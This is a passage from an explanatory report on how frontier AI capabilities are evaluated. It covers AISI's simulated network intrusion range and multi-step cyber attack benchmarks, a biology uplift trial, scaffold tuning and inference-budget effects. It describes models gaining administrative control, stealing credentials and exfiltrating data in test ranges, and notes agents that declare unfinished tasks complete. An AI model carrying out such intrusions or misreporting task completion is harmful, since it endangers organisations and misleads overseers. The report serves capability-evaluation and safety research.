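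If the runs were independent, twelve successes out of twelve put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network above 78% with 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence of its success rate on other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one. Estimating that rate would take many different networks, and this one took five months.

AISI had no human completion of Zero Energy to use as a baseline. If every model had failed, the institute could not have told whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible. The Astra models' successes showed that the task was possible, which made GPT-5.6 Sol's failures more informative. Those failures could still be due to a poor scaffold or too small a budget for that model.

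Leaving out a planted route in Zero Energy also let AISI see behaviour that its earlier ranges had not produced. When the models met an obstacle, they formed hypotheses about it, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools. A planted route mostly tests whether a model can find and use weaknesses that the designers already had in mind, whereas Zero Energy required something closer to security research.

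But when nobody knows the route in advance, an evaluator has to study each success to see what it means. A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI describes this starting position as "assumed compromise", as if an intruder had already gained a foothold. The results are therefore evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but not of whether they could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and test both starting positions.

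Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching for intruders, and no person or AI system responding to them. This is a serious omission because the median successful run takes 15 hours or more, which would give a real security team that long to notice something. AISI also switched off some Windows protections that did not work properly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

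Other omissions may have made the task harder than real life. The network had no real users or neglected old systems, which intruders often exploit. It also lacked the cloud services most companies now use, though it is hard to say whether adding them would have helped or hindered the models. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

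The test ended when a model gained administrative control, so it did not measure whether the model could then steal data or damage systems. AISI treats the results as a minimum, because a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. But the Astra models already succeed every time on this range, so further improvement could only reduce the time or cost.

### Human uplift trials

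Zero Energy did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Researchers can measure this with a human uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare how many succeed. The uplift is the difference or ratio between the two success rates. A model may know a great deal about a subject and still provide little uplift if its users can't apply its advice or could have found it online.

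*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. The trial tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work like that needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. All received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then assigned 77 to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

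The participants worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

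The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which was completion of the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. This is weak evidence either way, because so few people succeeded that two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Given the actual rate in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So the trial can't rule out an effect large enough to matter for safety, even though the main result slightly favoured the internet group.

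Measures of partial progress were more favourable to the model group. On growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on that task. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group had completed each step except the final step of assembling DNA.

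The researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in participants' skill. It estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, though a small harm is possible and a large benefit is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered test. The statistical model also assumes that results on one task are informative about the others.

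The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, so the model group asked for materials sooner but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model, perhaps because video is better than text at showing how to handle cells. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, so some of the models' abilities may have gone unused. But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have made the benefit much larger.

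Unlike the other designs, an uplift trial captures the difficulty that users may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. It therefore suits claims about novices much better than claims about what the model could do with an expert's prompts. The trial also came closer to real work than a timed software task does, because participants had to find their own methods and handle unfamiliar equipment. But the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one complete project. A real novice would have to manage all of this herself, though she could also study in the evenings and ask other people for help, both of which the trial prohibited.

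The trial also tested old models. When it began in June 2025, participants had Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI models such as o3 and GPT-4.5, all without safety classifiers. GPT-5 became available with about two weeks left, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and caution against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Evidence that a model falls short can go out of date quickly. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and its successor GPT-6 Astra solved every run it completed. Progress in laboratory work may be slower, since a novice still has to do the physical work by hand, but a trial of mid-2025 models can't show whether it is.

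A developer with a few weeks before release can't run an eight-week trial on each new model. It can instead compare the results of an older trial with the tested models' scores on biology benchmarks, to see how far high scores translate into help for a novice, and use that relationship to estimate from the new model's scores how much it would help. That would be much faster, but it assumes the relationship has stayed the same, and better models or more experienced users could change it.

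## Improving prompts, tools and scaffolds

When a model fails a well-built task, the fault may lie in the setup around it. The easiest way to find out is to change the prompt, the tools, the memory or the program that calls the model in a loop, without changing the model's weights. METR's 2024 guidelines were the first full account of how to do this. When METR published them, it had not yet run a complete evaluation that followed them, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses.

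### From the first run to the final score

The evaluator first splits the tasks into a development set, which she can study freely, and a test set, which she doesn't look at until she has finished the scaffold. Similar tasks should go in the same set. If two nearly identical exercises in repairing a small code library are split between the sets, a prompt written for the development exercise will also help with the test exercise, making a narrow trick look like general skill.

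The evaluator then runs the model on the development set with a basic scaffold. At a minimum, METR expects the scaffold to let the model reason before it acts, use a command line and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If the model follows instructions or uses tools noticeably worse than older models did, the evaluator fixes that first.

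Next she reads the failed trajectories and notes the mistake that made each run fail. METR sorts these mistakes into three types. Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and each has a fix that works on almost every task. For example, a bug may cut off part of the instructions, or the model may submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs are failures whose fix could hurt performance on other tasks. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to be less careful could cause mistakes elsewhere.

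METR counts a failure caused by a model's habits as spurious if an attentive person without expertise could spot and correct it, and if it recurs in the same direction. For example, an evaluator can warn a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but a warning won't help much if the model errs in both directions, because the problem is then poor judgement.

The evaluator fixes the spurious failures, makes a serious attempt to fix the others, reruns the development set and repeats the process. When she has finished, she runs the test set once. If a test run fails for a spurious reason, METR still allows her to fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the model continue, or count the run as a success.

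It is risky to count a failed run with a fixable mistake as a success, because the model could make another mistake after the first is fixed. In its preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o, METR examined 152 failed runs and classed 78 of the decisive mistakes as spurious, 68 as real and 6 as tradeoffs. For ten runs in which the model had suddenly jumped to an unsupported conclusion, METR went back to that point and sampled new actions until one followed from the evidence. Four of the ten runs then succeeded, and three of the other six got stuck repeating themselves. Some of the four might also have succeeded on an ordinary second try, so the repair may account for fewer than four successes.

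METR now reads fewer trajectories by hand and is more suspicious of successes. For METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher read the trajectories from tasks where one scaffold did much worse than another, and found a scorer that rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. A language model also scanned every run for cheating, and the researcher reviewed the ones it flagged. METR now also relies more on developers. The assessment in METR's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report* rests partly on the model's reasoning traces and on what OpenAI told METR about elicitation. OpenAI knows things about its model that METR could not find out in a short evaluation, but outsiders can do little to check what it reports.

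### Why tuning on the test tasks inflates the score

If the evaluator tunes the scaffold on the test tasks, hints about those tasks end up in the prompt. For example, a reminder to look in the configuration files helps a lot if things happen to be hidden there in the test tasks.

The score would rise even without hints. Suppose she tries 20 scaffolds on 50 test tasks and keeps the best, and that every scaffold has exactly a 50% chance on every task. The standard deviation of each score is about 7 percentage points, and the highest of 20 such scores lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

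50% + 1.87 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 63%

On new tasks, the winning scaffold's score falls back to 50%. The calculation assumes that the scaffolds succeed and fail independently. In practice they tend to fail on the same tasks, so luck raises the winner's score by less. If she picks the winner on the development set instead, luck inflates only the development score.

The development set has to resemble the test set, or it will mislead the evaluator. One of the three winning entries in ARC Prize's first milestone competition for ARC-AGI-3 got its top score with all its extra components disabled. Its author found that results on the public games predicted leaderboard scores poorly.

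### Which change repairs which failure

Instructions help when the model has misunderstood its situation. It may wait for approval that will never come, or claim that a language model can't use the internet. In METR's 2026 runs, GPT-5 often finished by offering to save its changes if the user wanted, although there was no user. One sentence in the prompt might correct that, and a worked example can correct answers in the wrong format. But instructions can also cause failures. Claude Code instructs models to keep to-do lists for long tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed only at step four that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

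Giving a model information it lacks can help more than getting it to put in more effort. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, froze failed coding attempts and let models revise each one once with different kinds of help. On short functions, a written specification of what the program had to do raised the share of hidden tests passed by 6 to 14 percentage points, while an irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. On larger projects the specification came from the reference solution, so evaluators couldn't supply a similar one without giving away part of the answer, but they can still check that their instructions mention everything the scoring requires.

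Tools let a model do things it does badly in text alone, such as exact arithmetic, or can't do at all, such as running a program. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model run code, the model wrote its own software for each game. In a maze game, it began with a route-finder, then added rules for combat and a model of the moving patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

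Showing an agent its earlier screenshots can reduce repeated actions and raise its success rate. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested small open models that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. Without earlier screenshots, the models succeeded on about 18% of tasks and tended to click the same menu repeatedly, because they couldn't tell whether the last click had worked. Success rose to over 25% with one earlier screenshot and 28.6% with four, then fell slightly to 27.2% with eight.

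When Lee and Choi gave models more history, the models stalled less but more often declared unfinished tasks complete. Self-checking is meant to catch this by having the scaffold make the model run its code, or compare its result with the instructions, before it submits. The measured benefit can be small. Lyu and colleagues found that showing models the results of public tests raised their score on hidden tests by at most 3 points, even though three of four frontier models chose that help at least 95% of the time. But the models could revise only once, and an agent that can test and revise repeatedly may gain more. A scaffold can also push a model to continue when it stops too soon. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* reports that agents used a smaller share of their budget as it grew, and that the researchers redesigned the scaffold to use the rest.

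If a model finds the right answer only some of the time, the scaffold can generate several answers and choose one. Before every action, METR's Triframe scaffold has one copy of the model advise on strategy, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated action. The scaffold must not use the hidden scorer to choose, unless the attacker described in the claim could also see which attempts had worked.

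Using several agents can help when one model plans badly or loses track of the plan among the details, but each handover between agents can also fail. When Lee and Choi gave planning and clicking to separate models, the success rate fell, partly because the planner wrote instructions that the other model's software couldn't read. Generating several plans recovered some of the loss but used many more tokens. Larger models also differ in which scaffold suits them. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, while Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.

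### Forty failures, sorted

In this hypothetical case, an evaluator has 60 development tasks and 60 test tasks. With a basic scaffold, the model solves 20 of the development tasks (33%), and the evaluator can then read the 40 failures.

| Cause | Failures | Type | Repair | Solved after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits unchecked with budget left | 8 | Spurious | Show the remaining budget; require a test run | 4 |
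| Waits for a user to reply | 5 | Spurious | Explain that nobody will reply | 3 |
| Tool crashes on long output | 4 | Spurious | Fix the tool | 2 |
| Scorer rejects a correct answer | 3 | Spurious | Fix the scorer | 3 |
| Loses early findings when the scaffold cuts the history | 4 | Tradeoff | Summarise old steps instead of deleting them | 1 |
| Flawed plan or reasoning | 12 | Real | Generate several plans and choose | 1 |
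| Lacks specialist knowledge | 4 | Real | None found | 0 |

The repairs turn 14 failed runs into successes, which would bring the total to 34. But when she reruns the whole development set, two tasks that the model used to solve now fail because the new summaries leave out a detail. The score after repair is 32 out of 60, or 53%. She would have missed these two new failures if she had rerun only the failed runs, and she would have reported 67% if she had counted all 20 spurious failures as successes without rerunning anything.

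She runs both scaffolds on the test set for comparison. The basic one solves 19 tasks (32%) and the repaired one solves 28. A crashed server caused one of the repaired scaffold's failures, and the model succeeds on the rerun, so she reports 29 out of 60 (48%), with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 61%. The development score of 53% is close enough to give no sign of serious overfitting, but only the test score supports a claim about new tasks.

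### How large the gains are

Percentage points on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted gains into a common unit, the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect. Let p(C) be the performance of a model trained with compute C, and p\*(C) the performance of the same model with the enhancement. They look for the larger amount of compute C′ at which an unenhanced model does equally well:

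p(C′) = p\*(C), compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

On a set of school mathematics problems, for instance, prompting the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM model to reason step by step improved its performance more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version would have. The larger version used about nine times as much training compute, so the gain from the prompt was equivalent to increasing training compute about ninefold.

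| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as share of original | Running cost, as multiple of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts and mathematics | About 0.1% | 1 |
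| Agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
| Second model choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |

Davidson and colleagues used published results instead of running their own experiments. These results often came from the papers that introduced each technique, which probably favours techniques and benchmarks that worked well together. The gains are also narrow. Toolformer, for example, translated no better with a translation tool. A multiplier also can't describe cases where a tool lets a model do something it could not do at all before. Davidson and colleagues found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning gave smaller gains in more recent models. Today's reasoning models reason step by step without being prompted, so evaluators should expect very little gain from adding the old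 prompt.

METR's 2026 comparison suggests that elaborate scaffolds may also add little to recent models. METR measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and compared them with the same models' time horizons in its own general scaffolds, ReAct for Claude and Triframe for GPT-5. Across many random resamples of the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7%, which shows no clear difference, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR had paired each model with the general scaffold that seems to suit it better, which made the products less likely to win, and it acknowledges that its adaptations of the two products were rough.

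Yet Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher with Claude Code in Zhang and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Pro. The two comparisons used different tasks and different weaker scaffolds, and how much a good scaffold adds depends a lot on how bad the alternative is. Claude Code and Codex are also designed for a person to check in occasionally, which nobody does during METR's tests.

### Which figure describes GPT-6 Astra?

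On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context management, and 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with the Standard harness. On the games and reasoning settings that the model solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total.

GPT-5.6 Sol's runs on the public games show that a harness can raise a model's score and make it more efficient. OpenAI observed that the model spent less time on each action once it could keep its reasoning between moves. When it also had summaries of older moves, it needed only a sixth of the output tokens.

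OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark, citing a score of 99.9%. TNW objected that an assembled system had earned that score, while OpenAI sells a model. ARC Prize prefers the lower figure for comparing companies and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. According to The Decoder, its co-founder François Chollet still allows general settings that every customer can use, but rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

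The 99.9% score is the better measure of what GPT-6 Astra can do. Any customer can switch on the same features, and tuning to the test is an unlikely explanation because ARC Prize measured the score on games it does not publish. The score is slightly inflated because it is the best of six reasoning settings, but the worst was still 96.7%. The 62.7% score is the right one to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the earlier standard harness. Neither of Astra's scores measures the model alone, because any model needs a program to pass it the screen and carry out its moves.

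### One scaffold for all models, or one for each

Evaluators who use the same scaffold for every model bring some models closer to their full capability than others, so a difference in scores can reflect how well each model suits the scaffold.

Tuning a scaffold to each model brings the score closer to the model's limit, but the score then also depends on who did the tuning and how hard they tried. A developer will usually work harder on its own model than on a rival's. TNW reports that an Nvidia harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. With gains that large, a ranking that compares one company's tuned score with another's untuned score can mislead badly. Chollet concedes that using different settings makes comparisons less equal, but considers this acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both tuned and untuned results.

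*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues for doing the same with time horizons, because much recent progress came from products like Claude Code and METR's own harness is almost certainly worse. METR's comparison weakens the claim about its harness for the two models it tested. The proposal is still sound, because the only way to know whether a tuned scaffold helps a new model is to try one. An evaluator who needs to support an upper-bound claim should tune the scaffold, and can also run a shared one to follow the trend. If she also has to rank models, she can have the same team spend the same number of hours tuning for each.

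### When to stop, and what to write down

Under METR's rule, an evaluator can stop once she has dealt with every spurious failure on the development set and addressed either every major type of failure or the five most important causes, with new kinds of failure appearing in their place. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could reach this point within a month.

However, the rule depends on how she labels the failures, and she may meet it while the score is still rising. She should also check that several rounds of changes bring no clear gain on the development set. METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the capabilities of OpenAI's o1 in the time it had, because small changes to the scaffold still raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

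A failure's label can also go out of date. In 2024 METR listed difficulty compressing a long history into the context window as a real failure, which an evaluator may leave unfixed. Two years later OpenAI offered a setting that did this. Even a team that had followed the rule perfectly would have to start again when such a feature appeared.

A record of the effort lets readers judge what a low score means, because evaluators who say they could not improve it may have tried for an afternoon or for a month. For every change they try, evaluators should log the failure it targeted, the development score before and after, and the hours and tokens it took. AISI's researchers also report the changes that didn't work, which saves colleagues from repeating them. METR asks for a written reason for every test run that fell short of the best possible score, so that an outsider can check the trajectories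 for spurious failures that nobody fixed. It also wants a second team to try to beat the score afterwards. If the runs that a developer excluded or repeated bring the total down significantly, METR treats that as evidence that the developer was gaming the evaluation.

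## Setting the inference budget

A scaffold that can keep a model working for hours makes no difference if the test stops after a million tokens. Every evaluation limits tokens, time or money, but readers often can't find out what the limit was. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources on how evaluators ran their benchmarks and found no token budget in 42 of them.

### Success as a function of tokens

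An evaluator can avoid committing to one budget by giving every attempt a generous limit and recording when it succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues give each attempt i its own curve:

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, otherwise 0

Here t is the number of tokens spent, sᵢ is the attempt's final score (1 or 0 on a pass/fail task), and κᵢ is the number of tokens it had used when it first reached that score. Averaging over all N attempts gives the cumulative success curve:

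S(t) = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ(t)

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, each with a limit of 20 million tokens. One succeeds after 0.4M tokens, one after 3M and one after 12M, and two never succeed. The score is 20% with a budget of 1M tokens per attempt, 40% with 5M and 60% with 20M. All three scores are correct, but they are hard to interpret unless the budget is reported with them.

To see whether a curve is still rising when the test ends, the researchers compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

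slope at the cap = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat a curve with a slope below 1 as levelled off. In the example, the score rises from 40% at 10M to 60% at 20M, so the slope is 20 ÷ 0.301, or about 66 points. But if the evaluator had set the cap at 10M, the slope would have been zero, because no attempt succeeded between 5M and 10M. She would have concluded that more tokens don't help, even though the third success came only 2M tokens later. With only five attempts, a flat stretch is weak evidence that the curve has levelled off, but it would be much stronger evidence with hundreds.

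The evaluator can find the score at every smaller token budget from the same long runs, provided that the model wasn't told its budget. A model told that it has only 1M tokens may work faster, and so score higher than the long runs had at that point.

### Seven benchmarks at larger budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. They added AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, though only Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 have results on all seven.

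The five main benchmarks used the same simple scaffold, with three changes from common practice. Each attempt had a budget of between 5M and 30M tokens. When the context reached 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary. The model could also submit up to 999 answers instead of one, but the run ended if a second model judged three answers in a row to be equivalent.

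Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, the feedback after each submission confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In the other five, the feedback showed whether the answer was correct, and a correct answer ended the attempt. In both cases, an attempt succeeded if any of its answers was correct.

| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget | Average gain |
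|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 1M | 10M | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | Up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | Up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 points (own scale) |

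These gains are measured from very different starting budgets. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew almost eightyfold, while the SWE-Bench Pro budget slightly less than doubled. More tokens also help on software tasks, where AISI found a gain of about 25% between 1M and 10M tokens, but the largest published budgets already capture most of the benefit. HealthBench scores, however, barely improved with a budget more than 600 times the usual one.

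The FrontierMath figure is unreliable. It comes from 12 public problems, so 11.7 points is between one and two problems, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. On TerminalBench the average gain was small, but all six models were still improving at the cap. All ten models on AISI's short hacking challenges were also still improving at 50M tokens.

### Reach, efficiency and reliability

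A newer model's curve may be higher because the model solves tasks its predecessors couldn't, uses fewer tokens on the same tasks, or succeeds more often on tasks they could already solve. McFadyen and colleagues call these reach, efficiency and reliability. They count a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts solve it, which excludes a single lucky success. They measured efficiency and reliability only on tasks within reach.

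Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded The Last Ones because it is a single task. Between the oldest and newest models, the estimated chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking challenges and 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four benchmarks and showed no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

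A small fixed budget can show that newer models are more efficient, but it tends to miss their progress on newly solvable tasks, which tend to be hard and need longer runs than the budget allows. Average scores also hide some losses. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### When the model learns whether it was right

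Repeated submission helped on all five main benchmarks, but telling the model whether each answer was correct made a large difference on only one. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without it. McFadyen and colleagues found no significant effect of feedback on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

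A model keeps searching when feedback shows that its answer is wrong, but otherwise tends to settle on one answer and repeat it. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and 2% because it ran out of tokens.

Scores with feedback can overstate what people get from the model in practice. Someone who asks a hard question about ancient history usually doesn't know the answer, so they can't tell the model to try again. Feedback is misleading in a test of medical advice for the same reason. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model with feedback could simply work through the options. Open questions with only a few plausible answers have a milder version of this problem. Feedback is fair in a test of breaking into networks, because a real attacker can also see whether a stolen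 password works.

Even the scores without feedback are generous, because one correct answer among several is enough. Success rates fell on most benchmarks when only the first or last answer counted. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. They didn't fall at all on SWE-Bench Pro. A small pilot suggested that a second model could often pick the best answer on some benchmarks, so part of the difference may be recoverable in real use.

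### Long cyber attacks

The case for large budgets is strongest in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that AISI and Irregular ran on models released before and during November 2025. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10M to 50M tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further point takes more tokens than the last. The tests included enough runs to show the trend, but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

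Those tasks mostly test one skill at a time. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The model has to explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and finally copy data out of a protected database. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this attack and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

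Raising the budget from 10M to 100M tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needs only more money to get this improvement, not more skill. Newer models also got further on the same budget. At 10M tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. Progress was much slower on the industrial system, where the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

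In the later comparison by McFadyen and colleagues, three of five models were still improving on The Last Ones near the 100M-token cap. The oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off, but Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been stuck, whereas Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack. An evaluator therefore has to look at the height of a curve as well as its slope.

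Longer tasks need more tokens, which explains much of this. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking challenges, found the cheapest successful run for each, and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The relation is roughly a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person 60 times as long needs 60 times as many tokens if a is 1, and about 18 times as many if a is 0.7. AISI also gives a rule of thumb that a minute of human work takes thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions and a week takes billions. These round numbers grow faster than the fitted exponents imply, so they are only a rough guide. The human times are rough too. AISI put The Last Ones at 14 hours for an expert in its research paper and at about 20 in a later post.

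A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks determine the time horizon. For current frontier models, AISI estimates that raising the budget from 2.5M to 50M tokens increases the 80% horizon on its hacking challenges from about 2 hours to 14. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* cautions against reading such increases as success gained through ever more compute. If a task is twice as long and takes twice the tokens, the cost remains the same fraction of what a person would charge. The model needs more tokens per hour of human work only past some task length, where the returns level off.

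### One long run or several short ones

The evaluator can spend 20M tokens on one long run (serial use) or on several short ones (parallel use). In the earlier example, a single 20M run has a 60% chance of success. If each 5M run has a 40% chance, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%.

That calculation assumes all five attempts were at the same task and that their token counts differed by luck. If they were at five different tasks, the one solved after 12M tokens might need nearly that many every time, and no number of 5M-token runs would solve it. Real tasks seem closer to this second case. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues examined agents' results task by task and found that the number of tokens needed to solve a given task varies within a narrow range on a logarithmic scale. The smooth overall curve comes from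 adding up many tasks, each of which becomes solvable at its own budget.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
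| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23M–30M |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9M–10M |

Splitting the inference budget across fresh runs helps almost immediately when the model answers from knowledge and reasoning alone. If the model has to build something step by step, each run needs enough tokens to make progress, and splitting the budget across ten runs too early leaves them all unfinished. Newer models benefited less from splitting, and GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with the budget split across ten runs than with a single run.

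The HealthBench gain is probably overstated, because it counts only the best of ten attempts, as graded by a language model. The grader makes large errors, though it is too harsh about as often as it is too lenient. Such errors cancel out in an average, but the attempt with the best score is often one that the grader overrated. The researchers' conclusion that the errors cancel out therefore doesn't hold for this gain.

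Very long runs eventually lose to fresh starts on another kind of task. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, gave four commercial coding agents up to 100M tokens per session on 14 problems that have no perfect solution, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up code for graphics chips. They rated each agent's best result so far on the Elo scale, known from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. This scale gives independent attempts a predictable rate of improvement. If one side makes n attempts and the other makes m, all equally good on average, the best attempt overall belongs to the first side with odds of n to m, so

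Elo lead = 400 × log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts therefore gains exactly 400 Elo points. An agent that learns from its own earlier work should improve faster. Several of the four agents did at first, but by the largest budgets all four were improving more slowly than this, averaged over all the problems. On one packing problem, three parallel sessions sharing 100M tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, which corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons. They also beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

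In a programming contest with the same scoring, the strongest human contestants kept improving for days and overtook the agents. METR (2026) also expects agents' scores to level off sooner than people's on most tasks today as spending rises. So a model that matches an expert's first day of work may fall well behind by the end of the week, even if its budget covers the whole week.

Parallel runs have the same weakness as correctness feedback, because someone has to recognise which run succeeded. This is easy for an attacker trying to break into a server, but having one correct diagnosis among ten doesn't help a patient who can't tell which it is.

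### When more spending doesn't help

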